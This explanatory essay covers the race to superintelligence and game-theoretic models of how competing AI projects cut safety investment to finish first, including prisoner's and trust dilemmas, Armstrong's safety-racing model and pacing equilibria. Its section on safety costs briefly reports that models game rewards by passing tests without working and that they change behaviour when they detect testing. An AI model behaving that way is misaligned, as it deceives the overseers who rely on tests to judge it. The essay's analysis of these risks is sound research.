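# Safety investment, risk and conflict in the race to superintelligence

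## What a race to superintelligence is, and what safety costs in it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and researchers disagree about whether or when anyone will. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive work about as well as capable people. Because AI research is cognitive work, some researchers think superintelligence could follow soon after AGI.

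Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and the governments of the United States and China have a stake in who succeeds. A project is any company, laboratory or state programme that is trying to build superintelligence. Projects are in a race when there is an extra reward for finishing before rivals. That reward may discourage work on preventing harm, because a rival could finish first while a project spends time on it.

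### The field in late 2026

The most visible competitors are four American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They released twelve models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. In China, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The leading companies' models have similar scores. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, against 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on a test of multi-step professional work, though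 this was OpenAI's own comparison, as the Japanese news digest *今週のAIニュース9選* (FORSMILE, 2026) notes. All these scores are for released models, so a company with a stronger unreleased model could be further ahead than its scores suggest.

China's aims are less clear. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, but *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI is not yet the guiding goal for China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley.

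AI already does part of the work of building AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point to the crucial role in AI engineering of coding agents, programs that write and run software on their own. They see this as arguably the early stages of a loop in which AI improves AI. The loop may reach hardware too. In November OpenAI published results of chip-design work with the manufacturer AMD, and FORSMILE puts the gain at up to 14% in the design of a leading processor. Neither observation measures how much of the whole research effort AI now does.

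### Why arriving first might matter so much

A company or country that gets to AGI first could win markets and shape technical standards, according to the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). More alarmingly, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues from two trends that AI could greatly speed up research. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the population of "AI researchers" grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once the AI contribution rivals the human one, total research effort would grow much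 faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. In a race, growth this fast would turn a small lead in time into a large lead in power. If two projects follow the same 25-fold curve six months apart, the leader always has five times the follower's research effort, because half a year's growth is the square root of 25.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what a decisive military advantage would require beyond research effort. The jump in capability must be very fast, or rivals will see it coming and either keep up or interfere. It must also defeat existing deterrents, above all a nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate. Some analysts imagine superintelligence finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or running a missile defence that nothing gets through.

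There are good reasons for doubt at each step:

- **Diffusion.** If capability grows gradually, it spreads, and other states can maintain rough parity with projects of their own. CNAS adds that a state must still turn AGI into wealth and force at a tolerable cost, which may sometimes prove unworkable.
- **Espionage.** A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and whoever copies them can run the model. A thief can therefore close a gap that took years and billions to open. Katzke and Futerman recall that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.
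- **Physical bottlenecks.** Drug development and particle physics depend on slow or expensive experiments that no amount of thinking replaces. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect power supply to stop the growth of training runs after roughly another 10,000-fold increase, and chip production may bite as well.
- **Countermeasures.** The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

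To my mind these doubts weaken the prediction more than they weaken the race.

 A government acts on what it believes, and one that expects the winner to dominate will hurry whether or not the expectation is sound.

### What safety investment is, and why it costs speed

Safety investment is money, staff, computing power or time that a project uses to prevent harm rather than to move faster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models it as a tax on capability.

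The tradeoff between safety and capability is clearest in staffing. A researcher studying why a model deceives its testers could often be making the next model more capable instead. Safety experiments and the monitoring of running systems also use chips that could be training a successor. Testing adds time between the end of training and release, and if it finds a serious fault, the project may have to go back to training.

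A developer that delays or restricts a release loses customers, and with them revenue and experience of real use. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its checks or through one of its security products. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Katzke and Futerman warn that protecting a project from theft, by cutting it off from outside networks and watching its staff closely, could also put off the best recruits.

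Some safety work also improves the product, so the trade-off is not total. Developers commonly train models by rewarding measurable success, and capable models often find ways to get the reward without doing the task. Customers don't want software that passes its tests without working, so a company that fixes this problem makes its models both safer and easier to sell. More precise safeguards also improve the product by blocking fewer legitimate requests. TecAdmin reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 blocks such requests about 55% less often than its predecessor.

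Safety work overlaps with commercial work only on faults that customers notice. Very different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Work on faults that would appear only in a far more capable system, or only outside tests, earns little today, so a hurried project has the most reason to cut it.

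### Two dangers that feed each other

Loss of control is a disaster in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and cannot be stopped. A system could cause one without malice, by pursuing a goal that its developers specified badly and taking resources that people need. Conflict between projects is a separate danger that could arise even if every system did exactly what its owners wanted. It ranges from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and open war. The form of conflict that a race makes most tempting is a preventive attack, which uses sabotage or force to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

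A hypothetical case shows how the risk of an unsafe system and the risk of conflict can increase each other. Country A's project leads country B's by six months, and A plans to spend four of them testing its newest system. Then A learns that B has halved the gap. Four months of testing would now put A a month behind, so it tests for only one month to keep the two-month lead it had planned on. This makes A more likely to miss a dangerous fault. B's government sees A rushing to build something that may end B's independence, and starts to consider attacking A's data centres while it still can. A expects this, so it makes the work more secret and speeds up again.

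Testing for the full four months would have made A safer from its own system, but it would have given B longer to steal the model or attack. A project that slows down alone therefore takes on a risk it would avoid if both slowed down.

### Two games with different remedies

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the problem of slowing down together more precise. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own, though the outcome can still be bad for every player.

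Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, between ordinary development ("holding back") and a faster path that gives less attention to risk ("racing"). The numbers here illustrate their formula and are not estimates. The first country to reach AGI gets 10 and the second gets 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 6. A country that races alone comes first three times in four, so it expects 8 and the other expects 4. If either country races, both also bear a shared loss from the added danger.

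With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs are as follows, A's first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to a race. If B holds back, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. B's payoffs are the same, so in the only equilibrium both race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back.

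Now raise the shared cost to 3 and leave everything else alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The result is a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and prefers to race otherwise. If its rival holds back, A now gets 6 by holding back and 5 by racing. If its rival races, A still does better by racing, which gets it 3 instead of 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do.

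The switch comes at a shared cost of 2 because racing alone raises a country's expected prize by 2, from 6 to 8. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is A's better choice only when *p* is greater than 2 divided by the shared cost. A must therefore be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back if the shared cost is 3, but only more than one-quarter sure if it is 8. If the shared cost is 1, *p* would have to be greater than 2, which is impossible, so A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

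The two dilemmas therefore need different remedies. In the trust dilemma, each side needs reassurance. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing raise *p*, and Katzke and Futerman suggest a credible promise to hold back if the rival does too. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone achieve nothing, and a remedy has to change the payoffs. In the first table, a penalty of more than 1 point for racing makes mutual restraint stable, and a penalty of more than 2 makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. Sharing the gains also works. If the second country received 8 instead of 2, racing alone would add only half a point to the expected prize, less than the shared loss of 1, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma.

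Which game the players are in therefore depends heavily on how bad disaster would be and how likely it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post of August 2026, expresses the switch between games as a threshold probability of disaster. Suppose that winning brings a gain of *W*, disaster brings a loss of *D*, and nothing changes if nobody builds. Building alone is then better than not building only if the chance of disaster is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

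The results in the tables depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the shared cost is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country adds no danger by joining a rival that is already racing. Roussel and colleagues build their model differently and find that, if loss of control looks bad enough, a state does better to pause even while its rival races. The second assumption is that both countries see the danger alike. If instead A puts the shared cost at 1 and B puts it at 3, A races whatever B does, and B races too because it expects A to. Which game the United States and China are in is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what each government believes about the danger and about the other's beliefs.

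## A one-shot model in which teams cut safety to finish first

The two tables above give each country only two options, holding back or racing. A real project decides how much safety to give up, and it usually has several rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early and much-cited model of that decision. Each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing the others' choices, and the race then runs to its end.

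### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI and avoids disaster with probability equal to its own *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

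Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while another has 0.5 and chooses 0.2. The weaker team wins by 0.3 to 0.2, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds the AI successfully and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's success is. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

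Since no team can give up more than 1 unit of safety, µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting safety. Dropping every precaution makes up for the widest possible gap in capability if µ is 1, but only a quarter of that gap if µ is 4.

In this model, some team always builds the AI, because the teams can't choose to leave it unbuilt. But every team could make its AI completely safe, so any danger comes from the teams' own choices.

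### What each team chooses

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, and suggest that real teams might reach it as each cuts safety a little in response to the others' cuts. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. This is less odd than it sounds, since a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the AI is to build. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε, but the team causes that extra danger only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

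*s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if µ is at least *en*.

Now let each team know its own capability, *x*, but nobody else's. A team wins if all its rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/µ)^(*n*−1). Try a rule under which safety is proportional to capability, *s* = *kx*. A rival's score is then (1 − *k*) times its capability, so a cut of ε overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable. This raises the chance of winning by ε(*n* − 1)*x*^(*n*−2) / [(1 − *k*)µ^(*n*−1)]. Multiplying by *es* gives the gain, and the cost is ε(*x*/µ)^(*n*−1). Setting the two equal and cancelling leaves *ek*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, so *k* is 1/(*en* − *e* + 1) and

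*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if *x* is at least *en* − *e* + 1.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must go below *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops paying when *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means when *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

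*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least *e*.

In the earlier example the leader's advantage is 0.3. At *e* = 0.5 the leader can set its safety level at 0.6 without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. The runner-up could win only with a safety level below 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.3, and losing to a leader at 0.6 gives it 0.3. The weaker team's choice of 0.2 was therefore a mistake at that level of enmity. At *e* = 1 the payoff from losing is zero, so the runner-up would gain by undercutting, and the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to prevent it.

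### How much danger results

The probability of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* for the winning team over all the capabilities that chance might hand out. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, uninformed teams choose a safety level of 1/2. Under private information the winner's capability averages 2/3 and its safety level is half of that, 1/3. Under public information the leader's advantage, and so its safety level, also averages 1/3. The same calculation gives these risks of disaster at *e* = 1:

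| Teams (*n*) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages illustrate the formulas. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or *e* for any real race.

All the teams would do better if they all chose more safety. In the first row, two uninformed teams each have a 1/2 chance of winning and a 1/2 chance of success if they win, so each has an expected payoff of 1/4. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 1/2. Neither will choose it alone, because a team that cuts safety slightly from that point gains twice as much as it loses. The teams face the same trap as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that they choose from a continuous range of safety levels instead of two options.

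A higher µ lowers the risk in all three cases because a small cut in safety then makes less difference to who wins. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for teams to take almost no precautions. µ depends mostly on the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change it except steer research towards methods in which taking risks gives less of an advantage.

### Enmity

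Lower enmity also reduces the risk. At *e* = 0.5 the same three races come out as follows:

| Teams (*n*) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The improvement is smallest under private information. With two teams and µ = 1, the risk falls only to 33% as enmity approaches zero, because a weak team that insisted on complete safety would lose to an even weaker team that took more risk. The weak team therefore cuts safety just enough to stay ahead.

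*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) identifies two sources of enmity. States may already be rivals, as the United States and Germany were when both were developing an atomic bomb, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would be dangerous whoever won. When the technology offers only a small advantage, such as a slightly better fighter jet, even bitter rivals have little reason to take extreme risks.

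Fear of disaster matters too, because *e* measures how bad a rival's success would be compared with disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' model already allows disaster to be worse than victory is good, although Roussel and colleagues present this as an advance of their own model. Rescaling Roussel's payoffs so that disaster counts as 0 and victory as 1 turns them into Armstrong's, with enmity equal to the winner's advantage divided by one plus the harm from disaster. If the winner takes everything and disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, enmity is 0.1. For two teams with µ = 1 and public information, the risk is then about 10%, against 67% at *e* = 1. Persuading a government that disaster would be terrible therefore has the same effect in the model as making it less hostile.

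Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects.

### The number of teams

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. Among uninformed teams at µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own safety cuts are less likely to cause the disaster. Under public information, the runner-up also tends to be closer behind the leader when there are more teams.

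Under private information, adding teams does not always increase the risk. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%, but at µ = 5 it lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only teams with low capability take risks when µ is that high, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams. Adding teams starts to lower the risk at a µ of about 3.8, where the risk is already down to 5%, so this is a weak argument for encouraging more competitors.

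The assumption that every capability up to µ is equally likely is a bigger problem for the rule. It caps ability, so adding teams tends to bring the top ones closer together. Suppose instead that capability follows an exponential distribution, which has no cap and makes higher values steadily rarer. The average gap between the best team and the next is then the same for two teams as for two hundred. Repeating the derivations with that distribution gives a risk that does not depend on the number of teams, under either public information or no information. Whether merging two laboratories would make a race safer therefore depends on how ability is distributed among laboratories, which the model takes as given.

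*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reaches Armstrong's conclusion with a different model, in which an industry divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This supports the worry that more competitors mean more risk without assuming a ceiling on ability, but it does assume a fixed pool, and investment in AI has been growing fast.

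### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that giving teams more information increases the danger, even if each team learns only its own capability. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety because it will probably not win anyway, and stronger teams must then cut safety to stay ahead of it. The strongest possible team chooses a safety level of µ/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is never more than the µ/(*en*) that every uninformed team would choose.

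Learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Under public information the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a tiny advantage can take almost no precautions without losing its lead. Under private information the danger comes from weak winners, but a weak team wins only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. Private information is therefore safer when µ is high. When µ and enmity are both low, public information is safer, as the first row of the *e* = 0.5 table shows. Armstrong and colleagues' 2016 journal version recommends acting on the results only "should these results persist in more realistic models".

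The result on information does not fully hold when Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. In the original race, the higher score always wins, however small the margin. In their two-state version, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 65% of the time at *m* = 6 and 88% of the time at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the original one.

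Luck matters most when two states know they are level. In the original model they give up all safety, because even the smallest cut decides the race. Once luck is included, a cut of ε raises a level state's chance of winning by only ε*m*/4. Balancing this gain against the added risk of disaster, as before, gives a safety level of 2/(*em*), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, level states choose about 0.11 when *m* is 20, about 0.37 when *m* is 6 and complete safety when *m* is 2.

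Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, at an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, total risk is higher under public than private information only when *m* is above 6. Below that, public information reduces risk on balance, because a state that can see it is far behind stops taking risks, and states that can see they are close have less reason to cut safety. Having no information is still never riskier than having private information. Even without luck, the original formulas give almost the same risk at these values under private and public information, about 49%.

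So the advice on openness depends on *m*, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when success depends on searching widely for an idea that works. If superintelligence needs only larger versions of today's systems, *m* may be high, and publishing close scores could make the leaders more reckless. Publishing them could make the race safer if superintelligence needs an unforeseen discovery.

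The development of the atomic bomb illustrates how *m* might rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was putting far more money into the bomb and less of its effort into safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to greater decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have encouraged speed and secrecy too, so we can't tell from this case whether decisiveness caused the change.

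*Information in risky technology races*, a plain-language summary of the research, reports that leading AI laboratories published their results while still investing significantly in safety, contrary to the original model. Luck, reputation or the commercial value of safety work could explain this. The summary also cautions against relying heavily on any one model, including the one it describes.

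### Other assumptions that could change the answer

The model has each team choose its safety level once, which is a poor description of a race that lasts years. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI arms race* objects that a laboratory might invest much more in safety once its leaders believed their current work could end in catastrophe. Learning about its own progress would then make the laboratory more careful, contrary to the model. Repeated choices also let rivals respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously and find equilibria in which both slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain.

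A wide lead may be less reassuring when the race has several stages than in the original model, where it always makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. But when enmity is high, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of that work.

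The teams in the original model also learn nothing from each other's accidents and successes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies firms that can wait and learn from a rival's experiments. Competition can still lead some firms to release too early because they want the advantage of being first, but it can lead others to wait too long because they want to see what the rival finds out.

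The original model's assumption that only the winner's precautions matter is also doubtful, because a project that is behind still trains and tests powerful systems, and any of those tests could go wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level count for up to half of the total. This makes the race more dangerous than in the original model, because each state's precautions still slow it down just as much, while some of the benefit goes to its rival. In the simplest case, with two uninformed states, no luck, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, giving both states' precautions equal weight lowers their safety level from 1/2 to 1/4 and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%.

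Finally, the model fixes each team's capability in advance and subtracts one unit of score for each unit of safety. Real developers buy capability by hiring researchers and renting computing power, as *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) points out, so a rich project could respond to a close rival by buying more chips instead of cutting precautions. A contributor to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, questions whether safety and capability are so separate. Where they overlap, precautions slow a team less than the model assumes.

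### Sharing the winner's profits

If enmity drives teams to cut safety, a contract that makes losing less painful should make them safer. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a contract, the "windfall clause", in 2020, mainly for reasons of fairness. Firms that sign it promise to give a large share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong's model.

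The effect depends on the share of the prize that the winner gives away, *t*, and on how much the firms like the causes that receive it. Bova and colleagues measure their dislike on the same scale as enmity. A value of 0 means that a firm likes the donation as much as keeping the money, and a value of 1 means that it finds the donation as bad as disaster. If that dislike is *q*, the clause changes enmity from *e* to

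*e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *tq*).

Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5, a dislike of 0.2, and a clause requiring the winner to give away half the prize. The winner values the half it keeps at 0.5 and the half it gives away at 0.4, for a total of 0.9. The loser values the winner's half at 0.25 and also values the donation at 0.4, for a total of 0.65. Losing is now 28% worse than winning, compared with 50% worse without the clause. With µ = 2 and public information during the race, the risk of disaster falls from 23% to 13%. Each firm's expected payoff, calculated before it knows its capability, rises from 0.58 to 0.67.

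Giving away the whole prize works even better in this case. Winner and loser then get the same, so no firm has a reason to cut safety, and each gets a payoff of 0.8. A firm gains from a full pledge if its dislike of the donation is below about 0.42. With five firms, the limit rises to 0.67, which is above their enmity of 0.5. The race without the clause is so dangerous that they would accept giving the prize to causes they like less than a rival's success. Bova and colleagues let the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can benefit without joining.

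They also argue that firms would have little reason to abandon the clause once they learned who was ahead. This holds for a leader in a close race. If its advantage is 0.25, it can choose a safety level of only 0.5 without a clause, and its expected payoff is 0.5. A clause that gives away 56% of the prize would let it choose complete safety and raise its expected payoff to 0.89. But a leader whose advantage is at least as large as its enmity can already choose complete safety and keep the whole prize, so the clause only costs it money. In the example with µ = 2 and two firms, 56% of races have such a leader. A promise made before anyone knows who is ahead would therefore have to be in a contract that the eventual leader can't get out of.

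That contract could be hardest to enforce in the races where it matters most. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a firm with enormous profits might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner can divide the prize and give part of it away. That assumption holds for profits but not for military dominance, and a promised share of a rival's income would do little to reassure a state that feared the rival's decisive strategic advantage.

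## Whether rivals can slow down without an agreement

In a one-shot race, each team chooses only once, so it can't slow down and see whether its rivals follow. Real projects watch each other for years, and some of their leaders say they would slow down if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins from this exchange. Without a court or treaty to enforce restraint, projects will keep holding back only if each prefers to do so for as long as the others do.

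### A safety threshold that rises with time

The same two economists study a more flexible race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit of capability.

The safety threshold represents how much capability safety research and institutions are ready to handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below it. Once the more capable firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time, given that it has not struck yet. The hazard can grow as the leader gets further above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Systems above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so pausing removes the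 danger only once the threshold catches up.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

Two strategies matter most. Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where the two firms stand:

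- **Tied firms** race while they are below the threshold and move at speed *g* once they reach it. If they are a little above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
- **A firm that is behind** races until it draws level.
- **A firm that is ahead** does whatever pays best, given that its rival is racing to catch up. It may stop and wait at once, go a little further before waiting, or never wait.

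### When pacing pays

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. To keep the algebra short, let the hazard be the same, *h*, at any distance above it. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. A profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at a rate *x* is then worth 1/(*r* − *x*) in total, and a constant hazard works like extra discounting. If both firms pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β) without danger. If both race, profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. The two choices are therefore worth

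joint pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

joint racing: 1/(*r* + *h* − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger than the other, which means when

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, so α − β = 0.10, and the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm, so *g* = 0.5. By pacing, the firms then give up 5 percentage points of annual profit growth, and the pair prefers to pace once the hazard reaches 5% a year.

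When the hazard changes with distance, an "effective hazard" replaces *h*. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the changing one. If the danger grows during the race, patient firms have a higher effective hazard because they give more weight to the later years.

Two firms may both prefer pacing and yet each choose to race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Here, though, each firm sees the other's speed at once. If one speeds up, its rival matches it immediately, so it gains no lead and both end up racing. Pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium at exactly the hazard where the pair starts to prefer it. Below that hazard, pacing can't last. The rival of a firm that races can do no more than keep up, so either firm can get at least the payoff of joint racing by speeding up.

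Racing remains an equilibrium at much higher hazards. If a leader on the threshold slows to *g* while its rival races no matter what, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α and gets no restraint in return. It will slow down alone only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 15% a year with α = 0.30 and β = 0.20.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore has three regions. Of the two strategies in this example, only racing is an equilibrium below 5%, both are equilibria between 5% and 15%, and only pacing is an equilibrium above 15%. The table also assumes a discount rate of 15% and gives values as multiples of current annual profit. The next part explains its last column, which shows how long firms could hide their progress before pacing broke down.

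| Hazard per year | Joint racing | Joint pacing | Equilibria | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.1 | 10 | Racing only | None |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Both | 1.0 years |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Both | 3.1 years |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Both | 9.6 years |
| 16% | 4.8 | 10 | Pacing only | Any |

These figures only illustrate the formulas, because nobody has measured α, β or *g* for AI.

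In the middle region, the firms face a trust dilemma in which both prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a leader slows until its rival catches up, then learns that the rival never meant to slow down. The leader ends up with 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but it makes racing the better choice against such a rival.

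"Pacing only" has a narrower meaning than it seems. If two firms are exactly level and each is certain the other will race, neither gains by slowing down alone, even at a hazard of 16%, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. Racing still fails as a complete strategy because a firm with even a tiny lead would do better to slow down for a while.

Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. At a hazard of 8%, tied firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they race even under the pacing strategy, because waiting would lose them too much growth and they would be in danger the whole time. Firms that wait too long to start pacing may therefore never start.

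Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the first cutoff falls from 5% to 2% and the second from 15% to 6%.

Firms in the example accept almost a 5% annual chance of disaster before they consider pacing, partly because they count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down sooner. However, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can't slow its rise by cutting their safety investment, as real projects might.

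### Hidden progress

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the public has seen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this with a lag of *L* years between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees only deployed capabilities, and only these affect profits and the hazard.

A firm that has promised to pace can now race in secret. By the time its rival finds out, after a lag of *L*, the firm has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then races too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the rival never catches up. A longer lag means a larger lead and a stronger temptation to cheat. At a hazard of 8%, the firms in the table can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 3.1 years. At 6% the limit is one year, and it falls to zero as the hazard approaches 5%. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Above the upper cutoff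 the lag doesn't matter, because a firm does better by pacing even if nobody would ever punish it for racing.

Firms could shorten the lag by letting outsiders see their internal work. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an "embedded evaluator", such as the testing organisation METR, that would track a company's research from the inside.

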